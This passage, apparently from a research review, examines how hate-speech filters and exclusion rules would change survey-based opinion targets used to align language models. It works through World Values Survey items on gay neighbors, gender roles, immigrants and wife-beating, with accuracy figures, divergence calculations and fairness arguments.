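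Samory and colleagues also tried Perspective, a Google tool that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is and that websites used for moderation. On the tweets it did worse than any other method, including a crude rule that flagged every message containing a word such as "mother" or "waitress". Perspective detected sexism in aggressive messages but tended to miss it in neutral or friendly ones. Even the best filter had trouble with endorsements of inequality, such as "men should have more right to a job than women", which is the clearest case of prejudice among the five test answers.

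The scores above 90% are also less impressive than they look. Crowdworkers edited sexist messages to make them harmless with the smallest possible change, for example by changing a claim that women are less smart than men to say that they are less tall. A simple word-based filter's score then fell from about 90% to below 70%. The filter had learned which topics and words went with each label, including the first name of a television host. Adding some of the edited messages to the training data made the filters more robust.

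These filters are old, and today's large models would surely be better at recognizing a plain statement that men should come first. It is less certain that they would draw the line where a developer wants it.

### What a definition changes

A large language model can work as a filter without special training if the developer puts a definition of hate speech in the prompt. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested how much the definition matters. They broke down 20 definitions from research, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots into 14 elements, such as the target, the characteristic under attack, possible consequences and exceptions. They then recombined most of these elements into new definitions of different lengths, keeping the wording of each element the same.

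Three fairly small models used the definitions to label 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. The datasets were *Learning from the Worst*, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and HateCheck, a set of sentences that researchers wrote to expose particular weaknesses in filters. The table gives macro-F1 with no definition, then with the best of the 17 recombined definitions.

| Model | HateCheck | *Learning from the Worst* | Measuring Hate Speech |
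|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.8 → 80.1 | 72.1 → 74.2 | 75.9 → 74.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 → 81.7 | 56.1 → 62.2 | 79.1 → 78.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 72.2 → 76.3 | 61.0 → 64.2 | 74.2 → 75.5 |

Picking the best of 17 definitions after seeing the results overstates how much definitions help, and even so, three of the nine scores went down. Llama 3's training data may have included HateCheck, which would help explain why the model did so well there without a definition. Its score dropped by eight points when it was given the definition that HateCheck's creators used.

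The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Llama 3 flagged many harmless texts, while Mistral failed to flag many hateful ones. All three were least accurate on sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, such as one that calls people bigots if they say they hate gay people. Llama 3, the best of the three on HateCheck, got 94% of these wrong.

One of the elements, which says that attacking someone's personality, ideas or opinions may be offensive but is not hate speech, comes close to the distinction a developer needs. With this exception in the definition, Mistral wrongly flagged 23% of misleading but harmless sentences as hate speech, compared with 35% when it had no definition. But it also missed 29% of the real hate speech in two difficult classes, up from about 20%.

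*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports a larger test of nine models on five collections of comments, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful language. Average accuracy was 80.3% when the models received only the name of the category and 82.0% when they also received the right definition. Definitions, examples and automatic improvements to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made without them, and 21% of the errors that models had made with more than 90% confidence.

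The models did respond to definitions, including wrong ones. When the researchers supplied a narrow definition from another dataset, which required an attack on race, religion or a similar trait, the share of comments the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With a broad definition from online gaming, it was 13 points too high. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so a developer could not have used it to detect a wrong definition.

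Models readily follow a wrong definition, yet they keep most of their errors when given the right one. A likely explanation is that a model ranks comments by hatefulness in much the same order with or without a definition, and the definition mainly changes how far down the ranking it starts to flag them. Results from Casanova and colleagues fit this explanation, because the right definition left the quality of the ranking almost unchanged. The AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, was 0.868 without a definition and 0.864 with the right one.

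This is a problem for a filter based on Waldron's idea of equal standing. Such a filter should treat "men should have more right to a job" as worse than a crude joke about women drivers. If a model ranks the joke as worse, no threshold will remove the statement about jobs and keep the joke. A larger model may not help, since the larger models in this study were not consistently easier to correct. Mistral-Small, which corrected the largest share of its errors, also tended to abandon correct answers when given a wrong definition.

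### What models answer when they take the survey

Language models have not always avoided the hostile answers. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, the question about gay neighbors and compared its answers with those of people in different countries. PaLM's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Most Russians in the survey rejected gay neighbors, so a large share of PaLM's answers were probably hostile too.

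Results for later models are more mixed. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) tested four models on two sections of the World Values Survey, which contain all five test questions, without assigning the models a persona. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fairly consistently rejected traditional gender roles, including the idea that men make better political leaders. A small Qwen model gave conflicting answers about male political leaders and male business executives. Unlike most people in the survey, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 also chose immigrants and foreign workers as unwanted neighbors. Qwen's answer about giving jobs to nationals first seemed to contradict its answer about neighbors.

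There is only weak evidence that safety training has dealt with sexism better than with hostility to immigrants. Zhang and colleagues say they limited answers to three tokens, the word fragments in which models write, which leaves room for only one or two of the nine groups on the neighbor card and hardly any room for a refusal. A single answer also can't show how often a model would give it.

A model that always rejects "men make better political leaders" gives that view a share of zero, although about half the people in UNDP's figures agree with it. A model that always accepts gay neighbors differs from Swedish opinion by 2 points and from Nigerian opinion by 89. Safety training can therefore work like an unwritten exclusion rule, and it distorts a country's opinions most where the prejudice is most common.

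Researchers know little about how often models refuse these questions, partly because they avoid asking them. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, considered using the survey's questions on homosexuality and abortion but thought models were more likely to refuse them. They instead asked how important God is in the respondent's life, and their three models gave a valid answer to all 31,500 queries. The substitution was sensible for their study, but the results don't show how models handle the questions where an exclusion rule would matter.

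Models often contain more information about public opinion than their default answers suggest. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models for their opinions on 144 World Values Survey questions, as a percentage for each answer. They scored how closely these percentages matched each country's responses, from 0 to 1 (a perfect match). DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. On a question with four answers, these scores correspond to moving about 31 in 100 American respondents, or 64 in 100 Egyptians, by one answer.

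GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.83 to 0.90 when the prompt told it to pretend to be Chinese, and examples of real Chinese answers or a prompt in Chinese raised it slightly further. So prompting can recover some of the missing opinions without any training. But these scores are averages over many harmless questions, so a model could score well and still get the answers about gay neighbors badly wrong.

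### Whether training brings the answers back

Jo's experiment showed that training a small model on the share of respondents who chose each survey answer moves it closer to the public, even on topics outside the training data. But training a model to match one group better can make it match another worse. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the answers of the five demographic groups it had matched worst, all of them American. Before this training, 90% of its answers to the question about God for one group of American men were 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, while 37% of the men themselves had chosen 10.

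The training data left out the question about God, but the distance between Bielik's answers and people's answers to it still fell by 16.8%. After training, the groups it matched worst were all elderly Chinese people. The average answer is 6.7 in the United States and 2.8 in China, so a model that had only learned to rate God as more important for everyone would show this pattern. The same could happen with the test answers, so a developer who trains a model on Egyptian answers about women and jobs should check whether its answers for Swedes have become more sexist too.

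Some developers also train on survey data without using the share of respondents who gave each answer. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, a paper on protecting respondents' privacy, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) use a standard method that reduces everyone's answers to a question to the median. This favors the majority, as does the reward Ma and colleagues tried for guessing each respondent's answer. If 49% of people agree that men make better political leaders, a model that learns the median perfectly will never agree, even though its developer has no exclusion rule.

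### Side effects of training on survey answers

In the first results, training on prejudiced answers seemed to improve a model's ability to recognize abuse rather than weaken it. *CultureLLM* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on World Values Survey data for nine languages and tested it on 59 tasks, including detecting hate speech and offensive language. Qi and colleagues describe the improvement as notable.

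Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, examined where such gains come from. They trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the survey answers of ten cultures and had them judge whether texts from each culture were offensive. The average F1 score rose from 23.8% to 27.2% for the raw model, which had no training in following instructions, but fell from 30.0% to 28.0% for the ordinary chat version.

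Both versions gave fewer unusable answers after training, so Adilazuarda and colleagues suspect that the raw model had mostly learned to answer in the right format. If it had learned what each culture finds offensive, the version trained on Korean answers, for example, should have judged Korean texts best, but they found no such pattern across the cultures. Adding descriptions of everyday social situations to the chat version's training data raised its score by about 11 points. On this evidence, training on survey answers alone does little to improve or harm a model's ability to recognize offensive language.

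The effect on a model's moral judgments may be larger. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give the lowest rating to survey statements about one value, such as security or achievement, and to keep their usual ratings for the rest. They then showed the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models' verdicts shifted 5 to 19 points in the predicted direction on the paper's measure.

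The shift was 4 to 15 points for universalism, roughly concern for the welfare of all people, but there was no shift in the expected direction for conformity. So training a model to write numbers on a questionnaire can change how it judges situations that look nothing like a questionnaire. The method was extreme because it pushed every rating for the value to the minimum, and matching a real population would normally have a milder effect.

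None of these experiments tested whether a model trained on survey answers becomes more willing to write hateful material when a user asks for it. Nie and colleagues' results are a good reason to test this before releasing such a model.

### Which opinions each kind of filter gets wrong

A filter can't judge the word "agree" on its own, so the developer first has to turn each survey answer into a sentence. Agreement with the item about jobs becomes "Men should have more right to a job than women", and disagreement becomes "I don't think men should have more right to a job than women". The second sentence repeats the sexist claim to reject it, like the condemnations of hate speech that Llama 3 nearly always got wrong. An inaccurate filter could remove the egalitarian answer along with the sexist one.

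The table shows the mistakes each kind of filter is likely to make if the developer wants to exclude prejudice and keep ordinary disagreement.

| Filter | Prejudice it is likely to miss | Opinions it is likely to remove by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rudeness score | Any civil statement, including all five test answers | Rude remarks that have nothing to do with a group |
| List of words for groups | Remarks that hint at a group without naming it | Both sides of any question about women, gay people or immigrants |
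| Language model with a narrow definition | Polite support for unequal treatment | Sentences that quote prejudice to reject it |
| Language model with a broad definition | Less than with a narrow one | Conservative opinions about immigration or the roles of men and women |

A fairly accurate filter can still make more wrong removals than right ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 opinions are hateful, and a filter correctly classifies 82% of the hateful opinions and 82% of the others. Casanova and colleagues found this average accuracy with the correct definition. The filter will remove 41 hateful opinions and 171 others, so about four in five of the opinions it removes should have stayed.

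The 171 would probably not be a random selection. Hate speech mentions groups more often than other text does, so filters learn to treat the mention of a group as evidence of hate speech. A filter is likely to remove "Employers should give priority to people of this country over immigrants" because it names a group and gives it lower priority.

Developers can check for this by adapting the small edits that Samory and colleagues used. They could run three versions of the sentence about immigrants through the filter: the original, one that replaces "immigrants" with "people who live abroad", and one that swaps the two groups so that immigrants come first. A filter that removes the first and third versions but keeps the second is probably reacting to the word "immigrants".

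## What would each definition remove from the target?

Rules based on incitement or dehumanization would remove almost none of the five test answers. A rule against attacking or excluding a group would remove the answer that puts men first for jobs and probably the one that justifies wife-beating, but it is unclear whether it would remove the other three. A rule against offensive opinions would remove all five, along with many answers that few people would call prejudiced.

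The table applies these four exclusion rules to the content of each answer:

- The incitement rule removes answers that urge an audience to discriminate against a group, be hostile to it or use violence against it.
- The dehumanization rule removes answers that describe people as less than human.
- The attack rule removes insults to a group, support for harming it, and calls to keep it out of work, politics or shared spaces.
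- The offense rule removes answers that many hearers find insulting or strongly disagree with.

| Test answer | Incitement | Dehumanization | Attack or exclusion | Offense or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gay neighbors | Keep: a preference, which urges nobody to act | Keep: no comparison to animals or disease | Doubtful: a wish to avoid a group may not be a call to exclude it | Remove: hurtful to many hearers |
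| Men first for jobs | Keep: supports discrimination but does not urge an audience to practice it | Keep: gives women a weaker claim, not a lesser humanity | Remove: limits a group's access to work | Remove: many women would object |
| Men as leaders | Keep: a claim about ability | Keep: ranks women lower at one task | Doubtful: ranks a group lower but denies it no right | Remove: insulting to many women |
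| Nationals first for jobs | Keep: a view about hiring policy | Keep: says nothing about what immigrants are like | Doubtful: limits access to work, but by a status that many laws also use | Remove: many immigrants would object |
| Wife-beating | Doubtful: approves of violence without urging it | Keep: people can approve of hurting someone they see as human | Probably remove: condones harm to women | Remove: offensive to most hearers |

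Because the survey doesn't offer any dehumanizing options, the dehumanization rule removes no answers to these questions in any country, however much the respondents despise women or gay people.

### The doubtful verdicts

Meta defines social exclusion as denying people access to spaces and social services. A man who tells an interviewer that he would rather not live next to a gay couple has not denied them anything. But the effect is different when nearly everyone shares his preference. Suppose a gay couple has four neighboring households, and one randomly chosen adult speaks for each. By Equaldex's figures, the chance that none of the four would object is about 91% in Sweden and about one in 7,000 in Nigeria. Gay Nigerians could therefore find almost nowhere to live among willing neighbors, even if nobody called for their exclusion.

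Developers should keep this answer if they judge the sentence alone, but if they judge how the preference affects people, they should remove it where the preference is common and needn't worry much about it in Sweden.

Approval of wife-beating may not count as incitement either, but for a different reason. In his SSRC essay, Babak Bahador separates rhetoric, which describes what a group is or does, from responses, which propose what to do about the group. "A man can be justified in beating his wife" fits neither category, because it doesn't accuse women of anything or tell anyone to hit them. It gives permission, which can also do harm. UNDP points out that where people accept such violence, women find it harder to report it and to get away.

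A respondent who answers 10, "always justifiable", approves of beatings in every case, which is closer to incitement than answering 2. But even that respondent isn't addressing an audience or calling on anyone to act, so the incitement rule should probably exclude none of the answers on the scale. A developer who wants to remove these answers would do better to exclude approval of violence explicitly than to stretch the meaning of incitement.

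A definition would remove the answer that one group makes worse political leaders if it counts ranking a group lower as an attack, as Meta's older rules did. About 49% of people worldwide gave this answer, so one line in a policy can decide whether about half of the answers to the question stay in the target distribution.

Developers may or may not list immigrants as a protected group. A developer who copied Meta's rules would keep the answer about nationals, but one who added immigration status would remove it, which would exclude 29% of British answers to that question. The answer about gay neighbors makes up only 4% of British answers to its question, so the decision about immigrants matters more in Britain.

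What the offense rule removes depends on who hears the answer, so the rule is harder to apply than the identical verdicts in its column suggest. In a country where most people object to having gay neighbors, many would take offense at "I'd be happy to live next to a gay couple". If the developer counts everyone's objections, the rule can remove both answers and leave no target for that question.

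### What happens to the numbers

If a rule removes answers whose combined share is m, the remaining shares add up to 1 − m, so the developer multiplies each by 1/(1 − m) to bring the total back to 1. P is the true distribution and P′ is the edited one.

One way to measure the change is total variation distance, the smallest fraction of respondents who would have to switch answers to turn one distribution into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The removed answers lose m altogether and the remaining answers gain m altogether, so

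TV(P, P′) = ½(m + m) = m

Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio P′/P over answers drawn from P′. Every answer that remains has become 1/(1 − m) times as common, so the ratio is the same for all of them and

KL(P′‖P) = ln(1/(1 − m)) = −ln(1 − m)

In UNDP's figures, 46% of people agree that men should have more right to a job than women. Removing their answers makes every other answer 1.85 times as common. The total variation distance between the original and filtered distributions is 0.46, and the divergence is 0.62 nats.

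If we pick n people at random, the chance that none of them gives a removed answer is (1 − m)ⁿ, which equals e raised to the power of −n times the divergence. With m = 0.46, the chance for five people is about 4.6%, so a model that never gives those answers starts to look unlike the public after a handful of conversations.

| Answer removed | Removed share worldwide | Other answers multiplied by | Divergence in nats |
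|---|---|---|---|
| Men as leaders | 49% | 1.96 | 0.67 |
| Men first for jobs | 46% | 1.85 | 0.62 |
| No gay neighbors | 41% | 1.70 | 0.53 |
| Wife-beating (any answer from 2 to 10) | 25% | 1.33 | 0.29 |

The sources calculate worldwide figures differently. UNDP weights countries by population, while Pew Research Center's 40% for the jobs item is a median that counts large and small countries equally. With Pew's figure, the divergence would be 0.51 nats. The figure for gay neighbors is Equaldex's survey average.

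The divergence in the other direction, KL(P‖P′), is infinite because some real respondents gave answers to which P′ assigns zero probability. A model that matches the edited target perfectly therefore has infinite log loss on the original survey data, like the model in the car-free streets example that never gave answer C.

In practice, the loss would be very large but finite, because a language model's ordinary probabilities never reach exactly zero. If a model gave the removed jobs answers one time in 1,000 and kept the others in their true proportions, its loss on the original data would be about 2.5 nats above the minimum. Its score would get worse as it followed the exclusion rule more closely. A developer therefore has to score the model against the edited target, or use a measure that stays finite, such as total variation distance.

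A model's scores on the edited and original targets are not comparable, because an exclusion rule changes the shape of the target, which can raise or lower the score without any change in the model. *Speak vs. Know* gives an example of how shape affects the match. It compared the opinions of 66 countries and regions with the percentages that one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, stated when asked. Mongolia was the second-closest match because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options.

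### When the rule dictates the reply

On the neighbor question, respondents can only mention homosexuals as unwanted neighbors or leave them out. If the developer removes the first answer, the second rises to 100% in every country. A model that always accepts gay neighbors then matches the target perfectly, and the developer could have specified that behavior without any survey data.

The only complication is people who don't answer. In the United States, 12.7% mentioned homosexuals and 81.2% did not, which leaves about 6% who presumably didn't know or wouldn't say. Our World in Data's *Neighbors being homosexuals* (2025) counts "don't know" and "no answer" as valid responses. If a developer did the same, acceptance would make up about 93% of the edited target, and the other 7% would be people who gave no opinion.

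Two of the other questions have a similar problem. The item on political leaders has four options and no middle, so removing both kinds of agreement leaves only mild and strong disagreement. On wife-beating, removing every answer from 2 to 10 leaves only "never justifiable". The jobs item gives a developer more room because it has a neutral option, although the results can be strange. These are the World Values Survey's counts for Egypt in 2018, leaving out two people who said they didn't know:

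| "Men should have more right to a job" | Respondents | Original share | Share after removing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 809 | 67.5% | 0% |
| Agree | 264 | 22.0% | 0% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 56 | 4.7% | 44.8% |
| Disagree | 55 | 4.6% | 44.0% |
| Disagree strongly | 14 | 1.2% | 11.2% |

After the exclusions, the most common Egyptian answer is "no opinion", which fewer than one Egyptian in 20 chose. The edited shares are also much less reliable. Strong disagreement is now 11.2%, based on 14 people's answers, with a margin of error of at least five points either way, compared with under one point in the original data.

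A developer could avoid inflating the other answers by assigning the removed share to refusals. In the worldwide example, the model would decline to answer 46% of the time and give the remaining answers at their true rates. The total variation distance would still be 0.46, but the model would no longer exaggerate how many people disagree.

### Removing the answer, the question or the respondent

A developer can also delete the whole question or every respondent who gave the unwanted answer.

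| What the developer removes | Effect on the jobs question in Egypt | Effect on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 1,073 of 1,200 answers go, and the rest expand to fill the gap | None in the target |
| The question | No target for this question | None in the target |
| The respondent | Same as removing the answer | 127 people now represent Egypt on everything |

Unlike the other two options, deleting the question doesn't replace a country's opinion with an invented one. It also removes little data, since five questions would be only 0.2% of a dataset the size of GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 items. But as Jo's experiment suggests, a model trained on the rest of Egypt's answers may well still learn something like Egypt's view of women and jobs. Deletion also removes the egalitarian answers, which nobody wanted to exclude.

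Dropping respondents would remove the most from the target. Excluding everyone with at least one of the biases in UNDP's index would leave only 11.3% of people. A developer might still see this as the most principled option, because it would keep bigots from shaping a model's views on anything.

The share of people with no bias varies widely by country. It is 72.6% in New Zealand, 0.48% in Egypt and 0.11% in Pakistan. The Egyptian survey had 1,200 respondents and the World Values Survey's Pakistani sample had 1,995, so about six people would represent Egypt and two would represent Pakistan on every subject from taxes to religion. No Libyan men would remain.

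Even where many respondents remain, they are not typical. In Greece, 45% of women but only 26% of men have none of the biases. UNDP's averages imply that women are about 53% of the Greek sample, and they would be 66% of the people left. The target would shift towards women's answers on any question where Greek men and women differ.

UNDP's definition of bias includes the view that abortion is never justifiable. Dropping everyone with a bias would therefore cut the share who hold that view from 58% to zero, and a model trained on the remaining answers would represent a population in which nobody holds it.

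A milder rule that drops only people who reject gay neighbors has smaller effects within a country. In the World Values Survey's 2025 results for Greece, 19.2% of all respondents rejected gay neighbors, compared with 11.7% of those who placed themselves in the political center and 12% of those with higher education. Dropping everyone who rejected gay neighbors would increase the weight of centrists and of the highly educated by about 9% each, which would shift the target slightly on many political questions.

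The effects can be larger and in an unexpected direction when a developer pools several countries. In a pool with equal numbers of Americans and Chinese people, the rule drops 13% of the Americans and 71% of the Chinese, so Americans make up three quarters of those who remain. Americans rate the importance of God in their lives at 6.7 out of 10 on average, and Chinese people at 2.8. If the people dropped in each country are as religious as the rest, the pooled average rises from about 4.8 to 5.7.

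A rule against hostility to gay people would therefore make this target noticeably more religious. The true increase would probably be smaller, since Americans who reject gay neighbors are likely more religious than other Americans. A developer who looked only at the question about neighbors would miss the change.

### One rule, very different countries

The same rule barely touches some countries and replaces nearly all the answers of others. This is what removing the answer about gay neighbors would do, using Equaldex's figures:

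| Country | Removed share | Acceptance multiplied by | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.2% | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| United States | 12.7% | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| Russia | 66.1% | 2.95 | 1.08 |
| Nigeria | 89.1% | 9.17 | 2.22 |
| Jordan | 93.8% | 16.05 | 2.78 |

Denmark and Jordan are almost 92 points apart in the survey but identical after the edit. The edited target still describes public opinion in Denmark well, but it is nearly the reverse of what people in Jordan said.

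The jobs item has a similar gap. Removing agreement that men have more right to a job would take out at most about 170 Dutch answers, compared with 1,073 from Egypt's smaller sample. The Dutch figure is 8% of the 2,145 people the World Values Survey interviewed in the Netherlands in 2022. It is a maximum because 8% is the share of Dutch people with either of the two economic biases in UNDP's index, and agreeing with the jobs item is only one of them.

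The countries that would lose the most answers are often ones that language models already represent badly. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe earlier research in which models matched opinion best in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and worst in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. The share of respondents who reject gay neighbors averages 16% in the best-matched countries and 79% in the worst-matched. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the poor match to non-Latin scripts and a shortage of English-language training text from these countries, not to prejudice. An exclusion rule would add to this unintended mismatch by deliberately distorting the target for these countries.

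A rule can also affect groups within a country differently. In Greece in 2025, 85% of women and 62% of men disagreed that men make better political leaders. Excluding answers that agreed with the statement would remove at most 15% of women's answers but up to 38% of men's, and the edited target would make the two groups' views look far more similar than they are.

### Would a popularity threshold do better?

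A popularity threshold keeps any answer that enough people give. It gives bad results on real survey answers, although it avoids these arguments over definitions because nobody has to decide which opinions are prejudiced.

On the question about education spending and future generations, 8.2% of Americans called it "a lower priority" and 3.9% said it "should not be done". A 10% threshold would remove both of these harmless answers, which total 12.1% of responses. It would keep the rejection of gay neighbors, an answer 12.7% of Americans gave.

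A 25% threshold has a worse effect in Nigeria, where it keeps the answers of the 89% who rejected gay neighbors and removes those of the 11% who did not. The edited target then shows unanimous rejection, which overstates the public's hostility.

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures that help show what goes wrong:

coverage = views that people hold and the model gives / all views that people hold

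validity = views that people hold and the model gives / all views that the model gives

After the 10% threshold is applied, a model can still give two of the four American answers about education spending. Its validity is 100%, since people hold both views, but its coverage is 50%. Wu and Bodhwani note that checking for rare views in this way can reveal omissions that a single overall score would hide. But these measures don't help a developer decide which omissions are justified. Removing the hostile answer about gay neighbors also cuts coverage to 50%, and people do hold that view.

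The effect of a threshold also depends on how finely the survey divides the answers. For the Egyptian answers about men and jobs, a 25% threshold would keep only "agree strongly" and remove "agree", which 22% chose. EMERGE, a collection of survey measures from the University of California San Diego, records an older version of the question whose only options were agree, neither and disagree. On that version, all the Egyptians who agree would have picked the same option, and the threshold would have kept it.

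Whether an answer is excluded can also change over time. A third of Greeks rejected gay neighbors in 2017 and 19.2% did in 2025, so a 25% threshold would have kept that answer in 2017 and removed it in 2025, even though it was no less prejudiced in 2017.

According to Our World in Data's *Homophobic attitudes have fallen in Western Europe and the United States*, 75% of Americans, 70% of Spaniards and 61% of Britons said in 1984 that homosexuality was never or rarely justified. By 2022, the shares had fallen to 28%, 19% and 15%. A majority threshold applied in 1984 would have kept only the hostile answers in all three countries and removed the view that most people there later accepted.

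A threshold may still be useful for removing joke answers and data entry errors. These tend to be rare, so a threshold of one or two percent would be enough. It would remove none of the hostile answers in the table of countries, where the lowest figure is Denmark's 2.2%.

### Whose values does the rule impose?

A developer who doesn't use popularity to decide which answers to exclude needs another criterion. The developer can then be accused of cultural imposition, because a rule that excludes almost no Danish answers can exclude those of nine in ten Nigerians. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* asks what counts as reasonable, "and for whom", in any window of reasonableness.

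The unequal effect doesn't prove that the rule is unfair. A law against wife-beating also has more effect where wife-beating is more common. If women have an equal claim to work, they have it in Egypt as much as in Denmark, and a rule that protected only Danish women would be harder to defend than one that changes Egypt's target more than Denmark's.

People within a country also disagree with each other. UNDP stresses that activists and social movements contest these norms within their own societies. In the Egyptian survey, 69 people disagreed that men should come first for jobs. Excluding agreement with that statement would favor their view over that of other Egyptians, but it wouldn't introduce a view that no Egyptian holds.

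One weakness of this reply is that, according to Arab Barometer, most women in several Arab countries agree that men make better political leaders. A developer who removes the answer in the name of women's equality is removing what most women there said. UNDP's partial explanation is that people often go along with norms they don't privately support because others punish them for objecting. This is surely true of some of the women, but it would be patronizing to assume it of all of them, and a developer can't tell from the survey which ones hid their real opinion.

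The appeal to equal rights also covers less than its supporters may want. It gives the strongest grounds for excluding the answers that men should come first for jobs and that violence is permissible. It is a weaker reason to exclude the answer that men make better political leaders. UNDP cites the right of every person to take part in their country's government, but someone can think men usually lead better and still respect a woman's right to stand for office and win. It is also a weak reason to exclude a preference for nationals in jobs, since many governments do the same.

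Equal rights are also a reason to limit what a model does to people, but those limits don't require changing the record of what people think. A model that had learned that Nigerians don't mind gay neighbors would mislead a gay couple planning to move to Lagos. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* suggests that systems can treat harmful or oppressive views as risks or objections instead of presenting them as equal voices in a discussion. A model that treated answers to the neighbor question this way could warn the couple about the hostility they are likely to meet without expressing it, but only if the original 89% is still available somewhere.

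The charge of imposing values is harder to answer when a developer applies a principle selectively. Most Swedes say they would not want drug addicts as neighbors, and a rule limited to protected characteristics would keep that answer while removing the Nigerian one about gay people. A developer could reasonably defend this difference on the grounds that being gay harms nobody. But many Nigerians would say that they, like the Swedes, are objecting to conduct, and Meta's list of protected characteristics includes serious disease, which some doctors would say describes addiction. A developer who applies the rule in Nigeria should be able to explain why the Swedish answer stays.
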